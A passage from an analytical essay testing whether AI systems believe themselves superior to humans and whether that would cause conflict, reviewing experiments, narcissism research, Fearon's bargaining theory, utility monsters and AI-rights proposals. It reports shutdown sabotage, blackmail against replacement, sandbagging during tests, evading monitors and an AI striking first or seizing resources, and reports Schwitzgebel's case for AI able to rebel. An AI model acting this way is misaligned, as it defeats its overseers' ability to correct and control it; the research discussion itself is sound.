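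People can also hold each of these beliefs without any feeling. A man may know that he is taller than his brother without feeling proud of it. Pride and contempt affect behavior in ways that the belief alone does not. A manager who believes that a colleague is bad at statistics will check his figures but listen to him about everything else. If she feels contempt for him, she may ignore him even when he warns her of a fire. A functional version of contempt in a machine should also affect behavior unrelated to the original judgment, and researchers could look for such effects without settling whether the machine feels anything.

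### A guessing game

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested beliefs about ability with a well-known game. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is about 22, and one step further it is about 15. The steps lead down to 0, the game's equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own guess. The most common human guesses are between about 22 and 33, which corresponds to one or two steps of this reasoning.

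Kim gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three versions of the game, which described the opponents as humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Each model played each version 50 times, for 4,200 trials in total. Seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, either treated all opponents much the same or answered inconsistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, had a median guess of 50 against everyone. The other 21 clearly told humans and AIs apart, with a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against both other AIs and AIs like themselves.

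Kim concludes that these 21 models are self-aware and consider themselves the most rational players, followed by other AIs and then humans. But the models could make the same guesses by accurately predicting how their opponents will play. If a model expects humans to average 30, its best guess is two-thirds of that, or 20, and if it expects AIs to play the equilibrium, its best guess is 0. An economics professor might also guess 20 against the general public and 0 against game theorists, which wouldn't be evidence of vanity.

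The models' expectations also seem to have been about right. Against people who average between 22 and 33, the best guess is between 14.7 and 22, and 20 of the 21 models had a median guess in that range. Against other AIs, their median guess of 0 was only slightly too low. Some higher guesses raised the average to about 5.4, so the best guess would have been about 3.6.

A very low opinion of human reasoning would have led to higher guesses. A model that expected people to guess at random would have answered 33, and none of the 21 models had a median that high. The lowest median against humans was 12.5, from GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests that it expected people to reason further than they usually do.

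The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is much weaker. The median difference between the last two versions was 0, and the average difference was 1.15 points on a scale of 100. Nine of the 21 models had a lower median against AIs like themselves, while the other twelve had a median of 0 in both versions. Kim points out that guesses can't go below 0, so the game can't measure a further difference in those twelve. Still, 20 of the 21 models had a slightly lower mean guess when the opponents were "like you".

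Even that small difference may not mean that models have a high opinion of themselves. A model could guess lower against its own kind just because it can predict its own kind better. "Other AI models" could include weak ones like GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a model expects one opponent in ten to guess 50 and the rest to guess 0, it should expect an average of 5, which makes its best guess 3.3. The phrase "like you" rules out the weak opponents. It also suggests that the others will reason the same way and reach the same number, which would have to be 0 because no other number equals two-thirds of itself.

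The experiment therefore supports a narrow and true belief about ability, that people usually take fewer steps in this game than AI models do. Kim worries that such models might discount human advice or dominate joint decisions, which would be a problem if they extended the belief to matters that people understand better. But the game involved no advice or joint decisions, and Kim warns that the results may depend on the wording of the prompts.

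### When the human work is better

Whether a machine would be right to think itself more able than people depends on the task. The models that settled old conjectures have a good claim to superiority in parts of mathematics, but AI agents have a weaker claim in ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that agents could complete 16 percent of the projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5 percent eight months earlier. An agent that believed it was better than the professional would therefore have been wrong on at least five out of six projects.

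Models do seem to make this mistake. In Epoch AI's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so their preference can't be explained as accurate prediction, as the guessing game results can.

A model may favour its own work because it recognises the work as its own, or because it can't tell what makes the human work better. In Epoch AI's October round, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of the group's style to learn from but still produced a graph crammed with too much information, according to Hong and colleagues. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. A model that doesn't notice clutter when it draws a chart may also miss it when it compares two charts.

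Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model to compare the designer's chart with a cluttered one made by a different model, with no names attached. If it still preferred the cluttered chart, it would have poor taste in charts. If it preferred cluttered charts only when it had made them, it would be favouring itself. This matters for the superiority argument because better training in design could correct poor taste, whereas favouring itself might extend to every subject.

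Part of the problem is that AI systems judge work poorly in general. The Remote Labor Index tested whether AI judges could replace its expensive human evaluators, and The Decoder reported that they could not.

### A taste for AI-written text

A larger experiment tested whether models favour machines over people when they choose between goods. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write descriptions of the same items. They then asked the same models to recommend one of two options, which were the same item described once by a person and once by a model. The design follows studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names.

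Nobody told the models who had written each description. Thirteen human research assistants, about six for each type of item, faced similar choices and weren't told either. Their answers served as a check, because if people also preferred the AI descriptions, those descriptions might have been better. The only AI descriptions the assistants saw were by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI-described item.

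| Item | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-4 text: humans | GPT-3.5 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products and small or absent for films. Thirteen people are too few to measure human preferences precisely, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 89 versus 36 percent.

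Many models also tend to choose whichever option comes first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders. This stops the habit from creating a false preference, but the habit can still make a real one look weaker than it is. Suppose a model picks the first option 80 percent of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI-described item in 90 percent of the remaining cases. It will choose the AI-described item only 58 percent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

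Laurito and colleagues think the most likely explanation for at least some of the results is a halo effect, in which AI prose leads a model to rate whatever it describes more highly. In an earlier version of the paper, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), they also considered the possibility that models are "superhuman" shoppers that detect real signs of quality people miss. They thought this unlikely for products but were less sure about papers, because their human judges also liked GPT-4's abstracts, and a well-written abstract may be a sign of a well-written paper.

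A model that rates itself above others should prefer its own descriptions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this with the published data. The same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, giving 25 pairings of writer and chooser for each type of item. In five of these, the model judged its own text. For products, models chose their own text over the human text 78.8 percent of the time and other models' text over the human text 77.5 percent of the time. Across all three types of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero. An advantage of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data.

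Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer matters to its business. But the calculation uses public data, so others can repeat it. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Other studies that Żatuchin reviews give mixed results on whether models favour their own work. In one test of 20 AI judges on pairs of equally good answers, eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other. Another study found that on tasks with checkable answers, strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. A third found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Language models learn by predicting text, so prose from a similar model is likely to seem familiar to them. A model could prefer such prose for its familiarity without rating itself above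 other writers.

In one result that comes closer to self-favouritism, labelling an answer as the judge's own changed its score, even though the answer itself was the same. Experiments with such labels test premise 3 better than experiments with unlabelled prose, because the model has to respond to who wrote the text as well as to how it reads.

A shared preference for AI prose could still harm people, even if no AI system had formed an opinion about humans. If AI assistants did the shopping and chose as they did in the experiment, they would pick a product described by GPT-4 over an identical one described by its seller 89 times out of 100. Sellers would have to pay for AI writing or lose customers. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax", and it would put many people at a disadvantage.

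### Whose welfare counts for more

The best-known evidence on whether AI systems rate their own worth above that of humans comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 language models choose repeatedly between two outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and an asteroid striking the Earth. One choice was between saving OpenAI's model weights (parameters) from permanent deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness. The model could answer only "A" or "B".

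The researchers asked most questions ten times, swapped the order of the options, and looked for a set of scores that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much the score fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* scores 1 point higher on average and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

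The researchers used these scores to calculate exchange rates, or how much of one good had the same score as a given amount of another. To do this, they fitted the curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the scores for different quantities *N* of each good, such as lives saved in one country. For individuals, they measured welfare in quality-adjusted life years, in which a year in full health counts as one.

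GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some people. This is the most direct evidence that a language model has ranked itself above humans in worth, but it comes from one model that is now old. GPT-4.1 made a weaker claim, that it mattered at all, after researchers trained it to say it was conscious.

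The same method also ranked human lives by nationality and religion. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and one atheist's life as much as about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences if asked directly. If GPT-4o really held these views, its ranking of itself was only one of many strange biases. If it didn't, the method can produce rankings that the model doesn't hold, so the ranking that favours AI is also in doubt.

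The curve can also make a slight preference look enormous. If two goods have the same slope *a* and the first has a *b* that is 0.5 higher, one unit of the first is worth e^(0.5/*a*) units of the second. That is about 1.6 units when the slope is 1 and about 12 when it is 0.2, a slope at which the number of lives at stake has little effect on the model's preferences. An exchange rate of ten to one may therefore come from a slight preference combined with indifference to numbers.

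### Do forced choices create the preferences?

A common criticism of this method is that it creates the preferences it measures. If a lifeguard is asked which of two drowning strangers matters more and can't answer "neither", she will name one even if she has never thought about it, so her answer may reflect only the need to give one.

Mazeika and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. When models had no clear preference, they often picked the same letter whatever it stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick B. Because the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, these answers counted as an even split, which is how a model with no preference should score.

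The answers were also far too consistent to be random. If someone compared three outcomes two at a time and chose by coin toss, their preferences would be circular a quarter of the time, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent. GPT-4o's rankings remained similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed the wording or labels, or put the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work.

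Consistent answers don't show that a model had a preference before it was asked. A lifeguard who decided on the spot to favour the younger swimmer, and kept to that rule, would rank every swimmer on the beach consistently. A model could similarly apply a rule such as "favour whoever gets less attention", which might put AI systems above comfortable Americans. It would then give the same answers in every language without having any settled view of its own importance.

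A better test is whether the rankings predict a model's answers to open questions. The researchers asked, for example, which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their top-scoring option a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores therefore capture something that influences other answers, but they often fail to predict even what a model writes, and the model gives up nothing by saving a painting in a hypothetical fire. To show that a model values itself above people in practice, researchers would need a task in which it could actually protect itself by leaving someone else worse off.

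The study's other results fit premise 4 poorly. More capable models generally gave lower scores to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, with some exceptions. They also gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had changed. Omohundro's argument predicts the second result for an agent with almost any goal, even if the agent has a low opinion of itself.

### Expecting to win

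None of these experiments tested whether a model expects to win a conflict with people. The guessing game comes closest, since it has a winner, but a model that expects to win a game doesn't necessarily expect to win a conflict.

Some earlier experiments offer indirect evidence. The models that sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in Palisade Research's trials, and the early version of Claude that resorted to blackmail, behaved as though these moves might work. They may not have calculated their chances at all. If they did, they were judging only whether they could disable one script or pressure one executive, which is very different from believing they could defeat humanity.

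Researchers could measure a model's beliefs about its strength more directly by asking how likely it is to succeed at something people are trying to prevent, then letting it try in a sealed test environment. If it gave itself a 70 percent chance but succeeded in only 20 percent of the trials, it would be overestimating its strength. Researchers could also vary the defences. A model that attempted the task only when the defences were weak would be taking its own strength into account, even if it never described itself as strong.

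### Evidence of a feeling

Of the three beliefs, superiority in ability has the most support, though the evidence consists of models' judgements about particular tasks, some accurate and some too flattering. The evidence on worth is much thinner because it depends on GPT-4o's answers to forced choices. The only evidence on strength is indirect and comes from the shutdown and blackmail tests.

The experiments with games, descriptions and forced choices did not measure pride or contempt. A system with a belief about how AIs and humans rank, but no emotions, could have produced all of these results, and a preference for familiar prose doesn't require even that belief. Models have sometimes declared that AIs are superior to humans, most strikingly after training on insecure code, but those declarations seem to be part of playing a villain. Gemma's despairing responses to number puzzles show that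 a model can also express a very low opinion of itself.

Researchers could look for a functional form of contempt by testing for the side effects contempt has in people. They might have a model repeatedly beat human players at the guessing game, then give it a correct warning from one of those players about an unrelated problem, such as a bug in some code. As a control, a second model would play the same games but receive the warning from someone it had not played against. If the first model ignored the warning more often than the second, its low rating of the player would have extended beyond the game, as contempt does. Researchers could also search for an internal direction that represents contempt, check whether it becomes active when the model reads human work, and steer the model along it to see whether its judgements change.

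## Whether a sense of superiority leads to conflict

According to premise 4 of the superiority argument, an AI system that concludes it is superior to humans will want to dominate them or stop serving them. Nobody has tested this directly in machines, but psychologists have studied how people who think highly of themselves treat others.

### What people do when they feel superior

*Dangerous Ideas* (Eidelson and Eidelson, 2003) reviews research on conflicts between ethnic, national and religious groups and picks out five beliefs as especially worth studying: superiority, injustice, vulnerability, distrust and helplessness. A group that doesn't think it is better than its neighbours can still believe that they have wronged it, threaten it or can't be trusted.

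The review doesn't show how much a belief in superiority adds to the risk of conflict. Lyubansky, Ashmon and colleagues studied the five beliefs in a prison. Their paper, *Conflicting Views on Closed-System Conflict*, points out that Eidelson and Eidelson chose these beliefs because, in theory, they were likely to push groups toward conflict. Testing whether they do requires reliable ways to measure them.

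An AI system might more easily come to believe that it is vulnerable than that it is superior, because its developers really can delete it. The early version of Claude that resorted to blackmail had just read that another system was about to replace it.

Bushman and Baumeister (1998), in *Threatened Egotism, Narcissism, Self-Esteem, and Direct and Displaced Aggression*, tested individuals in two experiments. In the first, 260 students each wrote a short essay on abortion and were told that another student, who didn't actually exist, would mark it. Half got their essay back with poor marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!", and the other half got high praise.

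Each participant then played a reaction game in which the slower player heard a blast of noise. The opponent was the supposed marker. Participants chose how loud their opponent's blast would be, from 60 to 105 decibels or no noise, and if they won, they also controlled how long it lasted. Bushman and Baumeister combined loudness and length into one measure of aggression. They used only the first round, before participants had received any noise.

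Narcissism was linked to aggression in the experiments, but self-esteem, or thinking well of oneself, was not. The researchers measured narcissism with 40 true-or-false statements, such as "I am more capable than other people." In the first experiment, narcissism accounted for about 14 percent of the differences in aggression among insulted students (a correlation of 0.37) and 3 percent among praised ones (0.18).

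The second experiment, with 280 students, added an innocent third person as a possible opponent. Narcissists were more aggressive than others towards someone who had insulted them, but not towards the third person or someone who had praised them. This overall pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. *The link between narcissism and aggression* (2021), a review of 437 studies with 123,043 participants, found a correlation between the two of 0.29 with provocation and 0.12 without it.

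Bushman and Baumeister conclude that the most dangerous people are those with "a strong desire to regard themselves as superior beings", whether or not they believe they are. This counts against premise 4, which derives the motive from the belief. But self-esteem is not quite the same as a belief in superiority, since a person can think well of himself and equally well of everyone else. The narcissism test also includes a direct claim to superior ability, so the experiments don't fully separate believing that one is superior from wanting to believe it.

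The finding would apply to a machine only if the machine cared about its rank and treated criticism as a threat to that rank. The Bing chatbot behaved somewhat like an insulted narcissist when it insulted a reporter who had brought up its errors, but Gemma apologised and expressed despair when researchers kept rejecting its answers.

In *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had participants play the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, the participants predicted how well they would do compared with the other players. On average they overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

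*Finger length ratio (2D : 4D) and sex differences in aggression* (2007), another study of a simulated war game, found that highly narcissistic men had more than ten times the odds of attacking that other men had. If other men attacked 5 percent of the time, ten times the odds would mean attacking about 34 percent of the time. The study also measured social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, which is closer to the motive in premise 4 than narcissism is. Its effect on unprovoked attacks did not follow the predicted pattern.

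The link between overconfidence and attack would carry over to machines more easily than the other human findings, because a player only has to overestimate its chances to attack unwisely. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a simulation study of overconfidence in war, suggests that overconfidence can bring evolutionary advantages, which may help explain why people have it. Machines don't share that evolutionary history, but they can still misjudge their chances. An agent that overestimates its chance of evading a monitor may try to evade it when a better-informed agent would not.

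### When two sides can't agree on a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why such mistakes matter so much. He starts by asking why wars happen at all, since fighting harms both sides. If they could foresee the result, both would do better to divide the prize accordingly without fighting.

Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Both think A has a 70 percent chance of winning. A expects a fight to be worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, so it will accept any share above 60. B expects a fight to be worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so it will let A have up to 80. Any split that gives A between 60 and 80 is better for both sides than fighting.

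Now suppose that A thinks its chance is 90 percent, while B thinks A's chance is 60 percent. A expects 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a fight, so it demands at least 80. B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so it offers A at most 70. No division satisfies both, even though neither hates the other or thinks itself more important.

In general, let *p*ₐ be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and *p*ᵦ be B's estimate of A's chance. Let *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ be the costs of fighting as fractions of the prize. A demands at least *p*ₐ − *c*ₐ and B offers at most *p*ᵦ + *c*ᵦ, so a deal is possible only if

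*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ ≤ *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ.

If each side would lose 10 by fighting, their estimates can differ by up to 20 percentage points before a deal becomes impossible. If they would lose much less, a much smaller disagreement is enough to rule out a deal.

Contempt could lower A's net cost of fighting. If both sides agree that A has a 70 percent chance of winning, but A also gets 25 units of pleasure from beating B, its net cost is −15. A then demands at least 85, while B still offers no more than 80, so no settlement satisfies both. Premise 4 can therefore hold in this model, but only if A's pleasure from the fight exceeds the two sides' combined costs.

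An accurate belief in one's own strength doesn't cause a fight. If both sides put A's chance of winning at 95 percent, B expects to lose 5 by fighting and would rather give up the whole prize. B avoids war but ends up with very little. An AI system that was plainly stronger than people might never need to fight them, because they would give in. In this model, a side also has little protection if it can't inflict losses on the other. If A is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it has no reason to accept less than the full 100.

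Fearon gives three reasons why two sides might disagree about their strength. Emotion can distort their estimates, as when leaders believe their own speeches about their soldiers' courage. War is also complicated, so experts with the same facts may reach different conclusions. And each side may know things that the other doesn't. Fearon argues that only the last reason can lead fully rational opponents to disagree. But it isn't enough by itself to explain why they fight, since they could avoid a costly fight by sharing what they know.

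Governments often don't share what they know about their military strength because they gain by bluffing or by keeping their plans secret. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had said so. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" quotes a historian who found that many Russians viewed the Japanese military with derision. That contempt may have helped cause the war by making Russia underestimate its opponent.

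An AI system and its developers would keep similar secrets from each other. A model might hide an ability during tests, and a company might hide some of its monitoring so that the model can't learn to avoid it. The company could then be confident that it can shut the model down while the model is confident that the company can't, even if both are reasoning well from what they know.

Fearon thinks few disputes are all-or-nothing, since the sides can add payments or take turns. He mentions Mafia bosses who avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Although a system is either on or off, a company could similarly compromise over a shutdown by promising to store the model's parameters and run it again later. This helps only if the model cares about running later and trusts the company.

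### When one side is growing stronger

The second problem in Fearon's account is that two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, even when they agree about their strength and know which deal would suit them both. Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in this way.

Suppose people and an AI system are competing for a prize worth 100 this year and another worth 100 next year. Each side would lose 10 by fighting a war, and the winner would take both prizes. People would have a 70 percent chance of winning this year but only 10 percent next year. If they fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 this year. Next year the system will demand at least 80, because it could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war, which leaves people at most 20. Peace is worth no more than 120 to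 them, so they do better to attack now.

The system expects only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from a war this year, so both sides would prefer a deal that, over the two years, gave people 140 and the system 60. But once the system is stronger, it will have no reason to hand over the remaining 40. It may sincerely promise to, but people can't rely on that promise. A system that expects people to attack may also strike first or hide its progress.

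This problem can arise without anyone feeling superior. It could even be worse between rational opponents than between friends, because friends might keep a promise that no longer benefits them.

### Greater ability without a wish to rule

Superiority in ability gives premise 4 its weakest support, because large gaps in ability can exist without leading to war. Parents are better than their small children at almost everything, doctors know far more medicine than most of their patients, and chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades.

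Parents and doctors are good evidence that superiority need not lead to conflict, because they have power over the people they look after. Chess programs alone are weak evidence, since they couldn't act on a wish to dominate even if they had one. Greater ability doesn't usually make parents and doctors hostile, but it does give them a reason to overrule people for their own good. Parents, for example, decide their children's bedtime and whether they see the dentist.

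Doctors used to withhold cancer diagnoses from patients much more often. In a 1961 survey of doctors at a Chicago hospital, Donald Oken found that about 90 percent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s at another American hospital, about 97 percent preferred to tell them. The profession's standards had changed, but doctors hadn't become less knowledgeable, so the gap in ability between doctors and patients can't by itself explain how doctors treated them.

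Love restrains most parents, while professional standards and the threat of lawsuits restrain doctors. A capable machine might lack such restraints. The examples of parents and doctors show that greater ability doesn't create a wish to dominate, but a more able system might still be unsafe if it had some other reason to overrule people.

### How humans treat animals

Humans' treatment of animals supports the superiority argument better. People generally consider themselves smarter and more important than other animals, and they slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. They also drain marshes and clear forests where animals live. If machines came to regard humans the way humans regard these animals, people would have good reason to worry.

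Contempt and indifference would lead to different patterns of harm. Someone who despises animals will hurt them even when he gains nothing by it, while someone who is indifferent will hurt them only when it is useful or when avoiding it would be a nuisance. Some people torment animals for fun, but most of the harm comes from farming and building. A farmer usually crowds hens into a shed to produce cheap eggs, and a company floods a valley to generate electricity.

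The gap in ability between people and animals doesn't explain which animals people hurt. Pigs are about as clever as dogs, yet many people who eat bacon would be horrified to eat their dog. People treat the two animals differently mainly because they want different things from them and are more attached to dogs.

The belief that an animal is inferior can also come after the decision to use it. In a 2012 experiment by Brock Bastian and colleagues, people who expected to eat meat soon thought the animal it came from had less of a mind than people who expected to eat fruit did. They seem to have lowered their opinion of the animal to feel better about eating it. In premise 4, the belief causes the harm, but in this experiment, expecting to eat meat affected the belief.

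A belief in superior worth can still make harm more likely by removing a reason not to do it. Suppose an action benefits a person by 1 unit and harms an animal by 10. Someone who counts the animal's loss in full won't do it, but someone who counts it at a twentieth will see a harm of only 0.5 and go ahead. Both have the same motive, the gain of 1, and the second person's low opinion of the animal only makes them readier to act on it.

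The same would be true of a machine. In the off-switch calculation, harm to people might count against disabling the switch. A machine that considered people less important would give that harm less weight. But a machine that had never assessed people's importance might give it no weight at all, like the traffic controller that runs over pedestrians in Yudkowsky's example. A system could therefore disregard people with or without a sense of superiority.

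### A machine whose welfare outweighs everyone else's

The best case for premise 4 relies on moral reasoning rather than contempt. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that always gains more happiness from what it takes than others lose. Utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the most total welfare, seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves for the monster. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism.

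Hoel warns that an AI system could come to see itself as a utility monster. If it believed that it was conscious and accepted utilitarianism, it might conclude that favouring AI was always right, even if this meant killing every human. Hoel says this would be "an actual alignment success", not a case of a system going rogue. The system would be faithfully applying a moral theory that many thoughtful people hold.

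Suppose a power station gives the 10,000 people of a town one unit of welfare each per day. The same electricity could run a million copies of an AI system, each with a tenth of a unit. The copies' total would be 100,000 units, compared with 10,000 for the town, so a utilitarian system would take the electricity even though each copy would consider itself far less important than a person.

The conclusion needs at least five premises:

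1. The system has welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for it.
2. Its welfare and people's welfare can be measured on the same scale and added together.
3. It gets more welfare than people do from the same resources, and can't get as much without taking theirs.
4. The right action is the one that produces the largest total, and nobody has rights that stand in the way.
5. The system does what it concludes is right.

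Many philosophers reject the fourth premise. They think a surgeon may not kill one healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. By the same principle, it would be wrong for the system to cut off the town's electricity. The fifth premise may also be false, since a system could work out what a moral theory requires and still not do it.

Doubt about the first premise offers some protection. If the system thinks it has only a 1 percent chance of having any welfare, the copies' expected total falls to 1,000, and the town should keep its electricity. But if the system could run a hundred million copies, their expected total would still be 100,000. A utilitarian that multiplies chances by amounts can always conclude that the town should lose its electricity if the amounts are large enough.

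A system might also count each unit of its own welfare for more than a unit of anyone else's. Unless it had a reason for treating itself as special, it would just be selfish. The utility monster counts everyone's welfare equally, so it would give up the electricity to another AI that could make better use of it, and it could sincerely regret what happened to the town.

GPT-4o's answers to forced choices ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but a ranking like this is much weaker than the moral theory in the fourth premise. Someone may think her own life matters more than a stranger's and still believe it would be wrong to kill the stranger for his house.

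### An equal that refuses to serve

Another claim in Premise 4 is that a sense of superiority could lead a system to refuse subordination. But people who consider themselves equal to others don't like being slaves either. Conflict might therefore begin because humans treat an AI system as inferior when it regards itself as their equal.

In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that some AI systems should be capable of such a conflict. He discusses Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who has humanlike intelligence and emotions and wants only to serve the girl she belongs to. She ends the book in a junkyard, content with her life. Schwitzgebel thinks that making someone like Klara would be an atrocity, because her makers left her unable to value herself as other people's equal.

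He calls a system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He argues that safe and aligned systems can't reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression, but that any AI system with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both. He concludes that no such system should be safe and aligned.

Self-respect in Schwitzgebel's sense doesn't rule out work or sacrifice. He describes a man called Cam who has cleaned up in a student cafeteria since the 1980s, likes the job and spends his weekends riding his motorcycle through the desert. A robot with self-respect could choose a similar life, but it would quit if conditions became bad enough. Schwitzgebel also thinks it can be admirable for a soldier to die to save a child, but a mistake for him to die to spare a friend a 5 percent risk of death. A fully aligned system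 would have to be willing to make even the second sacrifice if people wanted it to.

A system with this kind of self-respect wouldn't need to believe it was superior to anyone. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that claimed to be conscious similarly asked for privacy and autonomy without claiming to outrank people. If Bushman and Baumeister's results apply to machines, secure self-respect should be less dangerous than a craving for superiority.

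Klara poses a problem for the idea that subordination causes conflict, because she is completely subordinate and would never rebel. Subordination leads to conflict only if the system objects to it, so a developer who cared only about safety might try to build a system like Klara. Schwitzgebel objects on moral grounds, but he expects classical utilitarians to disagree, since a world full of delighted servants would contain a lot of pleasure and little suffering.

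His first premise also depends on a demanding definition of safety. Most people would call a neighbour safe if he never attacked anyone except in self-defence, even if he sometimes put his own interests first. An AI system could have self-respect and still be safe in that ordinary sense. But a neighbour's mistakes do limited damage, whereas a very powerful system that wrongly believed it was oppressed could do irreversible damage. The belief that one has been treated unjustly is one of the Eidelsons' five dangerous ideas, and people often hold it sincerely when they are wrong.

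Schwitzgebel takes such risks seriously, but he advises against designing AI systems to be safe and aligned unless people know that the systems lack humanlike moral standing. He would allow an exception if a safe and aligned AI person were the only way to save humanity. His advice would avoid the conflict but would be hard to follow, because he also thinks that even a century may be too short to settle which systems have that standing.

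### Rights as a safety measure

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, reach a partly similar conclusion starting from a concern for human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that current law puts humans and capable AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

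Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps the peace and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that corporations and states, which aren't human either, already have such rights. People and AI systems could then make many small trades that benefited both. A bare right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict because it would give neither side anything to gain from continued peace. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the proposal, adds that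 a side could abandon a promise of peace when keeping it became inconvenient.

Suppose that peace in the illustration also allows trade worth 0.5 a year to each side for ten years. Lasting peace is now worth 8, while attacking a peaceful opponent still brings only 4, so a side that expects peace does better to keep it. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, since it would get 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but only if each side expects the other to keep it.

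The proposal works only while trading with people is worth more to the system than taking what they have. Suppose a farming community uses its land to produce goods worth 100 to the system, while solar panels on the same land would be worth 1,000. The system would gain by taking the land unless that cost it more than 900. The law could impose such a cost, but only if courts could enforce their judgments against a system that might be stronger than the police.

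Property rights could also speed up the shift in power that makes peace hard to keep. An AI system that worked day and night and spent little could lawfully buy a large share of the economy, and people who foresaw this might want to stop it early. Hoel argues that granting AI systems rights as persons would rapidly lead to human disempowerment. Salib and Goldstein's case for these rights doesn't depend on whether AI systems are persons, but a system that owned most of the world's computers would be just as powerful whatever the reason for granting it rights.

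Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still occur. They also consider placing legal duties directly on AI systems, but argue that basic rights must come first. One reason this order makes sense is that a court can't fine a system that owns nothing.
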